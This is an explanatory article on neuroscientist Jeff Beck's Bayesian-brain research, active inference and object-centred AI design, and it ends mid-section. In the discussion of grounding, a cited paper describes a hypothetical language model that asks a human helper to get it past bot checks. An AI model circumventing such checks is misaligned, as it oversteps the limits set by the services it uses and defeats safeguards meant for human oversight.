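# Jeff Beck on Bayesian brains, active inference and aligning AI agents

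## Who is Jeff Beck, and what did his brain research show?

Jeff Beck is a mathematician who became a computational neuroscientist (someone who models mathematically what neurons compute) and then moved into artificial intelligence. Neuroscientists know him as a co-author of the theory of probabilistic population codes, which explains how groups of neurons could represent uncertainty. Since 2023, mostly in long podcast interviews, he has argued that AI agents should work the way he thinks brains do, by assigning probabilities to what is in the physical world and revising them as evidence arrives. The idea that brains do this, at least approximately, is called the Bayesian brain hypothesis. It has good behavioural evidence, but the evidence about neurons is much more contested, as a review Beck co-wrote makes clear.

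### From combustion to neurons

Beck earned his doctorate in mathematics at Northwestern University, where he studied pattern formation and complex systems. He told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025) that he focused on combustion synthesis, the burning of materials that never become gas. He then worked on neural computation with Alexandre Pouget, Peter Latham and Wei Ji Ma, his co-authors on his best-known papers. By 2014 he was at Duke University, and that year he was the journal editor for *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* by Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014). He was still listed at Duke in September 2024 on the review mentioned above, *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* by Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024).

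Beck worked at VERSES, a company that builds AI on active inference, a theory of agents from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He later founded Noumenal Labs, which applies the same theory to robots. In an undated profile, Noumenal Labs says its first commercial project is an autonomous system for managing vegetation on Texas solar farms, and that it has raised $1.4 million. Patrick Huembeli, a research consultant, lists work on the company's investor materials and fundraising strategy from December 2025 onwards. It is unclear whether Beck still runs the company in late 2026.

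Beck's main public platform has been Tim Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk. His first interview there, *The Bayesian Brain*, is from October 2023. The podcast's outline of it starts with Bayesian knowledge, moves to active inference and ends with steering emergent systems. The other interviews are *The probability approach to AI*, *We need AIs with PHYSICAL experience* (2025), the conversation of 31 December 2025 in which he described his doctorate, and one from 25 January 2026.

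### Bayesian inference, by way of two cues

Bayesian inference means updating the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data. Write *z* for the thing to infer, a latent variable that nobody observes directly, and *o* for the observation. Bayes' rule is then

p(z | o) ∝ p(o | z) × p(z)

Here p(z) is the prior, what the observer believed beforehand. The likelihood, p(o | z), is the probability of the observation if *z* were the case. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The prior and likelihood together make up a generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce observations.

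Suppose someone hears a bird calling from a hedge and can just about see it. Sight puts the bird 10 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and hearing puts it at 16 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two errors are independent and bell-shaped, and the listener has no prior expectation, Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves to give a third. This curve is centred on the average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. Sight has a precision of 1 and hearing a precision of 1/4, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the best estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2 degrees. Precisions add, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8, compared with 1 for sight alone, which means that even the less precise cue reduces the uncertainty. A prior expectation acts like another cue. If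 the listener expected birds to be straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the best estimate would fall to about 9.3 degrees.

People and animals do something close to this, and that is what convinced Beck. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that his conviction "had a lot more to do with behavioral experiments done by other people" than with his own research on how the brain does it. In these experiments, a subject gets two pieces of information about the same thing, and the experimenter changes their relative reliability from trial to trial, so a fixed habit such as trusting one's eyes would fail. Subjects adjust how much weight they give each cue to suit its reliability.

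Beck uses "optimal" in a limited sense. Some information is lost between the computer screen and the brain, but subjects behave as if they had combined what they did receive from the two cues in the best way, given their uncertainty about each.

### How adding spikes multiplies probabilities

Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget published their account of how neurons could do this in 2006. It starts from the fact that a neuron in the sensory cortex fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears. The variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson process, the standard model of random independent events. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, credit the 2006 theory with recasting this variability from a nuisance to a vital part of how the brain encodes probabilities and computes with them.

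Take a population of neurons, each with a preferred direction. Neuron *i* fires fᵢ(s) spikes on average when the true direction is *s*; the function fᵢ is its tuning curve. On one trial the counts are r₁, r₂ and so on. If the counts are independent and Poisson, the probability of the whole pattern is a product of terms of the form fᵢ(s)^rᵢ × e^(−fᵢ(s)) / rᵢ!. Now read that product as a function of *s*, since direction is what the brain wants to know. The factorials do not depend on *s* and drop out. The terms e^(−fᵢ(s)) drop out too, provided the neurons cover the range of directions evenly, because the average total number of spikes is then the same for every direction. What remains is

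p(r | s) ∝ exp( Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) )

Each spike from neuron *i* adds log fᵢ(s) to the log-probability of each direction s. Distributions of this form belong to the exponential family. The theory requires "Poisson-like" variability, in which the spike counts r still enter the exponent linearly, as h(s)·r for some set of functions h(s). It does not require exact Poisson firing or independent neurons.

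If one population of neurons encodes sight and another encodes hearing, with the same h(s), multiplying their likelihoods gives exp(h(s)·r₁) × exp(h(s)·r₂) = exp(h(s)·(r₁ + r₂)). The brain can therefore do the multiplication that Bayes' rule requires by adding spikes, which is about the easiest operation for a neuron.

In the hedge example, suppose every neuron has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The likelihood is then a bell curve centred on the average preferred direction of the spikes, and its variance is 100 divided by the number of spikes. If the visual population fires 100 spikes centred on 10 degrees, its variance is 1. If the auditory population fires 25 spikes centred on 16 degrees, its variance is 4. Pooling them gives 125 spikes centred on 11.2 degrees, with a variance of 0.8, and no neuron has to calculate a weight. If fog dims the scene, the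 visual neurons fire less, so sight counts for less on that trial.

Other operations are harder. To locate the bird relative to the body, the brain must combine the bird's position on the retina with the direction of gaze, then average over its uncertainty about gaze. This averaging, called marginalisation, cannot be done just by adding spikes. In 2011, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed that circuits could do it by multiplying pairs of inputs and dividing by the pooled activity, an operation neuroscientists had already described in real neurons.

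In 2008, Beck and eight co-authors extended the scheme to decisions. When neurons add up incoming spikes over a trial, they are multiplying the likelihoods from successive moments, so their activity at any instant encodes a probability distribution over the possible choices. The animal can stop gathering evidence when that distribution is narrow enough. The neurons can keep adding spikes in the same way even if the evidence gets better or worse during the trial.

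### Errors without noise

Behaviour is erratic, which is odd if brains are this good at inference. A monkey that follows the same moving dot twice will move its eyes along two different paths. Most models attribute this variation to noise inside the nervous system. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued that in complex tasks the larger cause is approximate inference, meaning that the brain computes reliably but uses a slightly wrong model of the world.

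Their example is a politician with two polling firms. Firm A asks 900 people a week and firm B asks 100, so the best combination gives A's figure a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1. A politician who assumes equal samples takes the plain average. If true approval is steady at 60 per cent, the correctly weighted figure varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the plain average with one of about 2.6. The extra variation comes from the wrong weights, with no added noise. Similarly, giving sight and hearing equal weight puts the bird at 13 degrees, with a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 instead of 0.8. That is worse than using sight alone, which has a variance of 1.

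Wrong weights in these examples amplify variation that was already in the cues. Beck and colleagues simulated a detector that had to tell whether a striped patch tilted 5 degrees left or right, with a little noise on each pixel. When they gave the detector a filter built for stripes half as wide, the standard deviation of its response grew 54-fold. They also simulated a network that combined sight and hearing through population codes. Adding neurons to a correctly connected network reduced the effect of randomness in the output spikes, because independent noise averages out. But the estimate stayed poor at every network size when the connections overweighted the less reliable cue.

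Errors can also arise without internal noise. All possible images of a handwritten 2, at every size and angle, form a curved surface in the space of images, and the 3s form another. A recogniser that approximates each surface with flat pieces will misclassify some clean, rotated 2s as 3s.

Beck and colleagues argue that evolution left the brain with bad approximations because nothing better is possible for hard problems. Their best example is smell. Odours mix more or less linearly, so the generative model is simple to write down. But mammals have about a thousand types of receptor, people can recognise tens of thousands of odours, and the time needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter. In vision, even writing down the model is impossible, since cars, for example, come in shapes that the viewer has never seen. This could also explain why the optics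 of the eye are so poor, since a better lens would help little if most of the loss happens in the inference.

The paper relies mostly on simulations and reinterpretations of other people's data, and later experiments only partly support it. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) identified inference as the main source of variability in human choices, ahead of sensory noise and random action selection. This supports Beck's view of where the variability arises, but it does not settle whether the inference is consistently wrong, as he proposed, or wrong in a different way each time. Acerbi and colleagues traced variability to noisy estimates of the prior and to the decision process, which they modelled as random. Their findings are harder to reconcile with Beck's paper, whose title begins "Not Noisy".

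### The sampling rival

The neural sampling theory is a serious competitor to population codes. It holds that the activity of neurons at any moment represents one guess drawn from the posterior, and that uncertainty shows up as the spread of guesses over time. For the bird, a sampling circuit might represent 11.9 degrees, then 10.4, then 11.3, and over many draws the values would form a bell curve centred on 11.2. Sampling takes longer than a population code, which gives the whole curve in a single snapshot, but it naturally handles beliefs about several interdependent things. Under sampling, activity should also become more variable as uncertainty grows, whereas in a population code more certainty means more spikes.

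This has proved very hard to test. Haefner and colleagues, a group that includes proponents of the rival theories, explain that the predictions depend on which latent variable the neurons represent, and an experimenter knows only which stimulus was on the screen. In the primary visual cortex, for example, raising the contrast of a striped pattern scales up the neurons' tuning curves without making them narrower. If the neurons represent the orientation of the stripes, this fits population codes well and counts against sampling, which predicts narrower tuning as certainty rises. But if the neurons represent how strongly various small image patches are present, sampling predicts roughly the same scaling. A circuit that samples over patches can even look like a population code to someone who analyses it in terms of orientation.

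In a third proposed code, the distributed distributional code, firing rates represent averages under the posterior instead of contributions to its logarithm. This makes marginalisation easy and combining cues hard, the reverse of a population code. Because inference needs both operations, Haefner and colleagues think different brain regions, or different stages of one computation, might use different codes.

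They conclude that all the theories can explain most of the data, at least qualitatively, with one possible exception that favours sampling. In complete darkness the visual system has no evidence, so its posterior should equal its prior. For any well-calibrated observer, the average of the posteriors over all natural scenes should also equal the prior. If neural activity consists of samples, the spontaneous patterns in the dark should therefore match the combined patterns that natural scenes evoke. Berkes and colleagues tested this in ferrets in 2011 and found the two statistically indistinguishable in mature animals. Population codes don't predict this match, because they relate activity to probability nonlinearly. Their defenders can reply that some circuits built on population codes produce spontaneous bursts that resemble evoked activity, but this shows only that the theory is compatible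 with the finding.

A more decisive experiment would be to cool or silence one brain area and measure activity in the areas connected to it. The sampling theory predicts that this activity would become less variable, while the population-code theory predicts that average activity would fall.

### Could a Bayesian model explain anything?

In 2012, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis raised a more basic objection under the label "Bayesian just-so stories". They argued that a theorist can find a prior and a generative model that make almost any behaviour look optimal, and that a theory this flexible explains very little.

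*Not Noisy, Just Wrong* arguably makes this worse. If theorists can appeal to approximate inference, departures from optimality also fit the theory, as long as someone can think of a suitable approximation. Beck and his colleagues did at least make predictions that could fail. Motion-sensitive neurons probably suit drifting stripes better than clouds of moving dots, so people should be measurably less certain about the dots even when both displays carry the same information. If internal noise caused the uncertainty, switching from stripes to dots should make little difference.

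Haefner and colleagues take the objection seriously and propose to forbid refitting. A prior or an inference algorithm estimated on one task has to predict behaviour on another, and a single set of assumptions has to account for tuning, variability and spontaneous activity together. Cue combination meets this standard fairly well. An experimenter can measure how variable a person's responses are with sight alone and with hearing alone, then use those measurements to set the weight given to each sense before the combined trials begin, which leaves little to adjust. But this kind of control is available mainly for simple tasks, and Beck's larger claims concern reasoning about a whole world of objects.

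Behaviour alone also cannot show that the brain contains Bayesian machinery, even when a Bayesian model fits that behaviour well. Any sufficiently flexible network will tend to produce Bayesian-looking answers after training on problems where such answers are rewarded, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a prior or a likelihood.

In a 2020 experiment, Walker and colleagues decoded uncertainty about a stimulus from trial-by-trial fluctuations in neural activity, and the decoded uncertainty predicted how the animals shifted their decision criteria. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, published in September 2025, neuroscientists found that mice bias their choices nearly optimally according to prior expectations. They found traces of these expectations at every level of processing, from early visual areas to motor regions, with loops carrying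 the information between levels. Contrary to the textbook account, the mice based their expectations on their own previous actions and not on the previous stimuli. Both results support the view that brains represent something like priors and posteriors. Neither result is evidence for population codes over the alternatives, and Haefner and colleagues still write that "the jury is still out" on whether the Bayesian framework can predict neural activity.

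### Free energy, active inference and the Markov blanket

Beck's arguments about AI also use three terms from Friston's work. Free energy is a score for an approximate belief q(z), given an observation *o* and a generative model:

F = E_q[ log q(z) − log p(o, z) ] = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z | o) ) − log p(o)

E_q means the average under the belief *q*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The last term does not depend on *q*, so changing *q* to lower F brings the belief closer to the exact posterior. The first form of F is practical because it avoids computing p(o), which requires summing over every possible hypothesis. In the hedge example, a belief centred on 13 degrees with a variance of 1.25 has a free energy about 2.1 units above that of the correct belief.

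Friston's free energy principle goes much further and describes anything that persists as if it inferred the causes of what affects it. The principle is narrower as a theory of neural coding. Haefner and colleagues class it as a special case in which neurons represent the parameters of *q*. Its best-known version treats every latent variable as independent of the others, so it cannot represent the belief that a bird is either small and near or large and far away.

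Active inference is an account of agents built on the free energy principle. An agent lowers free energy through perception, which changes its beliefs, and through action, which changes what it will observe. It uses one probabilistic model for both, and that model includes the outcomes it prefers. An agent looking for the bird turns its head towards the hedge because it expects the movement to sharpen its beliefs, bring about an observation it prefers, or both.

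A Markov blanket is the boundary that separates such an agent, or any other thing, from its surroundings. It consists of the variables which, once known, make the inside statistically independent of the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

For a brain, the blanket would be roughly the activity of the sense organs and the muscles. Anyone who knew all of that activity would learn nothing more about the brain by looking at the outside world. The boundary depends on the system being studied. Light is the input to the retina, for example, while the retina's output is the input to the rest of the brain. Modellers in neuroscience usually draw the boundary by hand, but Beck wants machines to find it themselves.

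## What kind of AI does Beck want to build, and why not a larger language model?

Beck wants to build AI from thousands of small models of physical objects, which a machine could combine the way an engineer combines parts. He accepts that large neural networks work, but he thinks they only approximate functions and that intelligence involves more than that.

### What the boom produced

Approximating a function means finding a formula that turns inputs into the right outputs, such as a stretch of text into its next word. A neural network does this by adjusting very many numbers, called weights, until the errors are small. In his December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck said people in the field usually credit the AI boom to automatic differentiation, the transformer and scale. He ranks automatic differentiation first. This software calculates how a small change in each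 weight would change the error, for any network a researcher writes down. Before it, researchers derived the learning rules for each new design by hand.

Backpropagation corrects a network's weights by passing errors backwards through it. When Beck was young, his field regarded this method as a dead end because the brain does not use it and the correction signal tended to vanish in deep networks. Automatic differentiation let people try one fix after another until some worked. This turned AI into an engineering problem, and engineers could then scale it up.

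Beck gives less credit to the transformer, the design behind most language models, which compares every word in a text with every other word. He cites Mamba, a network descended from much older models of changing systems, which gained much of the same ability once its developers made it big enough.

Beck concedes that a huge network with the right data will acquire an implicit picture of the world that is "more or less correct". That may be enough for prediction. But *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), which Beck co-wrote, distinguishes prediction from explanation. A good explanation uses only a few variables and still predicts well. For example, temperature, pressure and density summarise how a volume of gas affects its surroundings, so there is no need to track the position of each particle.

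### Why not ground it in language?

Grounding ties a model's symbols to something outside them. Beck says every model is grounded in its data, so the useful question is which domain the data should come from. Developers who connect an image system to a language model are grounding pictures in words. He thinks they chose words mainly because they wanted a machine they could talk to.

His first objection is that language leaves too much out. According to VoiceRank's summary of an earlier 2025 interview, he called it a thin, lossy summary of a richer internal model, and cited the neuroscientist Markus Meister's estimate that human output is about 10 bits per second. At that rate, an hour of talking carries 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. The estimate supports his objection less than it seems to, because it covers human output in general and so counts just as much against learning from recordings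 of people's movements. Beck also holds that science is nothing but prediction and data compression, so he can't treat losing information as a fault in itself and would have to show that language loses the wrong information.

His second objection comes from psychology experiments. An experimenter can monitor someone's behaviour closely enough to model their decisions accurately. Asked afterwards why they acted as they did, the person gives a reasonable-sounding explanation that contradicts the model. This is a good reason not to learn human motives from what people say about themselves, but a much weaker reason to distrust a bridge-building manual, because its writers could check what they wrote against bridges.

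Ramstead and colleagues add an evolutionary argument, based on the free energy principle, that anything that survives in an environment must come to model it. A cell models the chemistry around it, and a mammal models solid objects that move and collide. Beck calls these physical models the "atomic elements of thought", and people build their more abstract ideas out of them. If that is right, an AI meant to think like a person should also start with physical models, but it does not follow that every intelligent system should.

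Ma and Narayanan (2026) press this point in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the capacity to learn from experience. They argue that language models show prediction needs no grounding. The other three need an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does, but this could be the internet. Their example is a language model that has to earn money online. It writes and sells small programs, sees which ones earn the most, and asks a human helper to get it past checks for bots. Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. Their argument depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, and they expect that embodied systems will probably meet it first. Still, they identify a gap in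 Beck's case. He concludes that AI should be grounded in macroscopic physics because language alone is not enough, but a digital world with firm rules might also provide grounding.

### Lots of little models

Beck calls his alternative the "lots of little models" approach. A conventional developer would train one big network on videos of houses, but Beck would end up with thousands of models, each covering one class of object. A single book model, for instance, would allow for different sizes and colours. Developers could train some models on the insides of houses and others on parks, then combine the objects in a scene found in neither dataset.

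For this to work, objects that have never been combined before must be able to interact. A system with 1,000 types of object has 499,500 possible pairs of different types, far too many to learn one at a time. Physics avoids this problem by using forces. Anyone who knows how a ball pushes and how a door responds to a push can predict what happens when the ball hits the door. Beck wants machines to learn a generalised version of forces, a limited set of interaction types that every object has to use. The system then needs only 1,000 descriptions, one for each type of object.

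The system runs like a video game engine. The full library is like a game's list of assets, and the agent loads only the models it needs for its surroundings, perhaps 10,000 of them. It also tracks which objects are currently affecting each other. Ten thousand objects form about 50 million pairs, but if each object interacts with four others, only 20,000 of those pairs need tracking. A transformer doesn't have this sparseness built in.

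The agent also tracks how uncertain its predictions are for interactions it has not seen. Suppose it has only ever watched an ornament sit on a shelf. The shelf pushes up exactly as hard as gravity pulls down, whatever the ornament weighs, so the agent can't work out the mass by watching. If the mass could be anything from 0.5 to 5 kilograms, and a 5-kilogram bowling ball hits the ornament head-on at 2 metres per second and no energy is lost, the ornament should move off at between 2 and 3.6 metres per second. If it moves off at 2.5, its mass is 3 kilograms. The agent can get a good estimate from this one collision, provided it is still learning. Beck objects that developers usually switch learning off when they deploy a model.

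### A cat in the warehouse

Beck illustrates the design with a colleague's example. A robot that manages a warehouse has models of boxes, forklifts and workers, and one day a cat walks in.

The robot's models assign the cat's appearance a very low probability, so its surprise, −log p(o), shoots up. It then has to work out whether this is an odd-looking box or something new. Beck has long admired a rule for such cases, the Dirichlet process, and says that when he heard the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani explain it, he saw in it the scientific method as an algorithm. After *n* observations, the prior probability that the next one belongs to a new category is

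α / (n + α)

where α sets how readily the system adds categories. Take 99 earlier observations and α = 1, which gives a prior of 1 in 100. Say the existing models give the cat's image a probability of one in a million, and a vague model of "something else" gives it one in a thousand. Bayes' rule then makes it about 91 per cent likely that the thing is new.

The robot stops to avoid running the cat over and sends a picture to a server with a large bank of models. The server returns seven or eight candidates, mostly kinds of cat and perhaps a dog. The robot loads them and watches the animal. It might start with a 60 per cent probability that the animal is a cat and 40 per cent that it is a dog. If the animal then jumps onto a high shelf, which has a probability of 20 per cent under the cat model and 1 per cent under the dog model, the probability that it is a cat rises to 97 per cent. The robot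 keeps the cat model and drops the rest. According to VoiceRank, Beck's colleagues at Noumenal have described the same idea as a "marketplace of models".

Moving general knowledge to a server saves the robot a lot of computing, but somebody still has to train the model of the cat, and the example doesn't explain how. Beck acknowledged a few weeks later, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), that stopping is also a poor general policy. A robot that meets its first beach ball should poke it, as a child would. He would test this in simulation first, because the most informative experiment might be to kick the ball as hard as possible.

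### Wings, engines and specialists

Beck wants explicit objects mainly because he thinks invention depends on them. Someone who knows that a wing produces lift and a jet engine produces thrust can combine them to make an aeroplane. He calls this systems engineering, and says that an AI without an object-centred understanding can only retool old solutions. He says robots that learn household tasks by copying people have a similar limitation. They learn to put the groceries away without crushing the eggs, but not the physics that would carry over to another task.

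Beck dislikes the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for the same reason. He would rather have "collective specialized intelligences". He cites London, where he gave the January interview, as an example of what specialists can build once they learn to work together. He thinks the brain is also a collection of specialised modules that evolution kept recombining.

### What he borrows from deep learning

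Beck is happy to use neural networks where they suit the job, and he likes energy-based models, which Yann LeCun has promoted for many years. An ordinary network is trained by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss that depends on its inputs and outputs. In an energy-based model, the loss also depends on the network's internal states, so the system has to find good internal states as well as good weights.

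This is close to Bayesian inference, because energy is the negative logarithm of probability, give or take a constant. For the bird in the hedge, which sight put at 10 degrees and hearing at 16, the energy of each direction *z* is

E(z) = (z − 10)² / 2 + (z − 16)² / 8

The minimum is at 11.2 degrees, the same answer Bayes' rule gave. A pure energy-based model gives only this best guess, with no error bar. Beck would also measure how sharply the energy curves at the minimum. Here the curvature is 1.25, and one divided by 1.25 gives the correct variance of 0.8. This method, called the Laplace approximation, is only approximate for more complicated problems.

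He also likes LeCun's JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. It compresses both the input and the target it must predict, then learns to predict one compressed version from the other, so it doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. But a network can score perfectly by compressing everything to zero, so developers need extra tricks to prevent this.

JEPA has produced capable video models, but they do not seem to process physical events as people do. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared people with several models, including V-JEPA2, on videos that test physical reasoning. How difficult a video was for people had a correlation of only 0.38 with how difficult it was for the models. On the clips that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7 per cent and V-JEPA2 scored 50.4 per cent, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. This fits Beck's view that good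 prediction does not make a machine think like a person.

### Can Bayesian inference scale?

Exact inference is impractical for scenes for the same reason as for smells, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Thirty yes-or-no questions about a scene already produce more than a billion combinations. Beck says that better approximations have made large problems manageable over the past eight years or so. His current favourite is the normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between a simple bell curve and complicated data such as images. Because the mapping is reversible, the network can calculate the probability of an image from the matching point on the bell curve and from how much the mapping stretches space there.

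Flows seem well suited to the warehouse robot, except that they can give unfamiliar pictures higher probabilities than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found this in 2019 when they trained flows on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. A robot that relied on these probabilities might not register the cat as unusual.

Beck also uses natural gradients. Ordinary learning takes small steps that reduce the error. A natural-gradient step also accounts for how much each change would alter the probabilities, which often allows a much larger step. In the bird example, the error has a slope of −1.5 at a guess of 10 degrees. An ordinary step of one-tenth of the slope moves the guess to 10.15. If the system already has the right variance, a natural-gradient step divides the slope by the precision, 1.25, and reaches 11.2 in one step.

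When Beck described these tools, he admitted that most active inference models were still "relatively small toy grid world type models". He blamed a research community that preferred to show that its mathematics applied everywhere and wanted to be as Bayesian as possible even when cruder approximations would have scaled better.

The best evidence that the approach can go further is *AXIOM* (2025), an agent that learns simple video games from pixels, built by researchers at VERSES, Beck's former company. Beck is not one of the authors, though they thank him for discussions. AXIOM describes each pixel with five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and groups the pixels into blobs that stand for objects. It sorts the blobs into types by colour and shape, and keeps a shared library of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight. It predicts which motion comes next from the object's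 type and position, the nearest other object and the player's action. When nothing in the library explains what happened, AXIOM adds a new entry, using a finite version of the Dirichlet process rule. It also occasionally merges duplicate entries.

AXIOM learns one frame at a time, without backpropagation. On ten games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each, it outperformed popular deep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, and it had fewer parameters. This supports Beck's claim that built-in assumptions about objects save data. But the VERSES researchers designed the games, using single-coloured shapes and few interactions, and say they have not tried AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in the field. AXIOM also lacks a common language of forces. It learns what happens when particular types of object come near each other, so its results don't show whether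 a machine can predict how objects will interact if it has never seen them together.

### The novelty test, a year later

According to VoiceRank, Beck refused in the earlier 2025 interview to call a language model intelligent until it produced something novel that was not recombined from its training data. Several results in mathematics since then are candidates. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations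 of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called the solution "an incredible accomplishment".

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

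These results were not in anyone's training data. Beck could still call them recombinations, and the Riemann proof gives that view some support. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But an aeroplane also combines two ideas, a wing and an engine. If that counts as invention, so does the proof, and the 2026 results meet Beck's standard. They also contradict his claim that an AI needs an object-centred model of the physical world before it can do more than rework old solutions.

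In January, Beck predicted something like this argument, saying that even if AI could reproduce everything people do, someone would object that "it's just faking it".

He could reply more convincingly that these systems do more than predict the next word. Lean rejects any invalid step. This feedback comes from outside the text and is close to what Ma and Narayanan mean by grounding, but it has nothing to do with macroscopic physics.

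His distinction between prediction and explanation also still holds. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have nothing like the compact account that Ramstead and colleagues would call an explanation.

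### Where the models still fail

The models' remaining mistakes fit Beck's diagnosis better than their successes do. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16 per cent) in each of three runs. That count predates the addition of GPT-6-Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the abilities. The remaining difficulties included tracking things and understanding space, where a model of objects ought to help, but also reading text, where it probably would not.

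*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on questions that call for intuitive visual reasoning. Perception errors made up 53 per cent, failures to infer things the image did not show directly made up 41 per cent, and errors in abstract reasoning made up only 5 per cent. One of the two most common errors was misidentifying an object, a person or their role, which an object-centred model should prevent. The other was missing a decisive visual cue, which could just as easily come from poor vision as from lacking a model of objects. AXIOM's results can't show whether an object-centred model would avoid these errors, because the only objects it has had to recognise are plain coloured shapes.

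## How would a machine find objects, and when does an object count as an agent?

AXIOM groups pixels by colour and position, whereas Beck's own method groups things by how they behave. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that tracks many small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse, and infers which currently form an object, which form its boundary and which belong to the surroundings. Beck's account of agents builds on the same mathematics, because he regards an agent as a very sophisticated object.

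### Where does a thing end?

Scientists usually choose boundaries themselves. An engineer decides which components belong to a system, then models how the system turns inputs into outputs. A physicist marks out a volume of water and tracks what flows in and out. Researchers who use the free energy principle have mostly done the same with Markov blankets. They assumed that a blanket existed, specified its location and tied it to fixed components. Critics objected that this approach leaves out flames and living bodies, which constantly replace their matter.

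Beck and Ramstead start with three groups of variables: the environment *s*, the boundary *b* and the interior *z*. Each group changes according to its own law:

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + η_s

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + η_b

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + η_z

The functions f are the laws of motion, and each η is independent random noise. The environment and the interior do not appear in each other's laws, so they can affect each other only through the boundary.

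For anyone who knows the boundary's whole history, or path, the inside and outside are therefore independent. Knowing only its present state is generally not enough. Imagine a wall whose temperature drifts at random, with a room on each side that slowly follows it. If the wall was hot an hour ago, both rooms may still be warm, so one room's temperature is a clue to the other's even for someone who knows how warm the wall is now. In the simplest version,

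db/dt = −b + η_b,  ds/dt = −s + b + η_s,  dz/dt = −z + b + η_z

If the wall's temperature has a variance of 1, the rooms have a covariance of 0.5. Knowing the wall's current temperature reduces this to 0.25, and knowing its whole path reduces it to zero.

### Two objects of the same type

Boundaries also define types of object. Two objects are strongly equivalent if their boundary paths have the same statistics, because they then affect their surroundings in the same way, whatever they contain. They are weakly equivalent if only the steady-state statistics match, meaning how often the boundary is in each state over the long run. For example, suppose one warning light alternates between one second on and one second off, while a coin toss each second decides whether another is on. Both are on half the time, so they are weakly equivalent, but only the coin-toss light ever stays on for two seconds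 in a row. Weakly equivalent agents also earn reward at the same rate, provided the reward depends only on actions and outcomes. If the reward were one point for every second a light was on, both lights would average half a point per second.

When the boundary consists of observations and actions, its path statistics determine the object's policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. These statistics also determine how the environment responds to those actions, so an object's type depends partly on where it is.

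Beck and Ramstead then derive physical laws from boundaries, using the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum caliber. Among all the probability distributions over paths that satisfy a constraint, the principle picks the one that departs least from the physics already known:

q(path) ∝ p(path) × exp( −∫ λ(t) f dt )

In this expression, p is the known physics, f is the constrained quantity and λ(t) is how strongly the constraint must act at each moment. For a flame on a fuse, the known physics is that heat spreads and the fuse cools, and the constraint is that the temperature at the flame front equals the ignition temperature. Together they give the ordinary heat equation plus a point source of heat that travels with the front. Beck and Ramstead call the function that enforces such constraints an "ontological potential function" because it defines a kind of thing. However, the function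 only describes an object that someone has already picked out.

### Why the labels have to move

Having a Markov blanket is not enough to make something an object, because every element has one at every instant. In a row of connected elements, an element's blanket consists of its neighbours at the previous, current and next instants. Some researchers therefore add that an object must keep the same elements over time. On a burning fuse, this rule wrongly counts any stretch of string as an object and wrongly excludes the flame, which occupies new string at each moment.

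Beck and Ramstead let the labels change instead. As the flame passes a point on the fuse, that point goes from environment to boundary to object, then back through boundary to environment. A point cannot jump directly between environment and object. The algorithm looks for a labelling that gives a simple description of the whole system. It cannot check every labelling, because 200 points with three possible labels each allow about 10⁹⁵ labellings of a single instant.

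The generative model has three parts:

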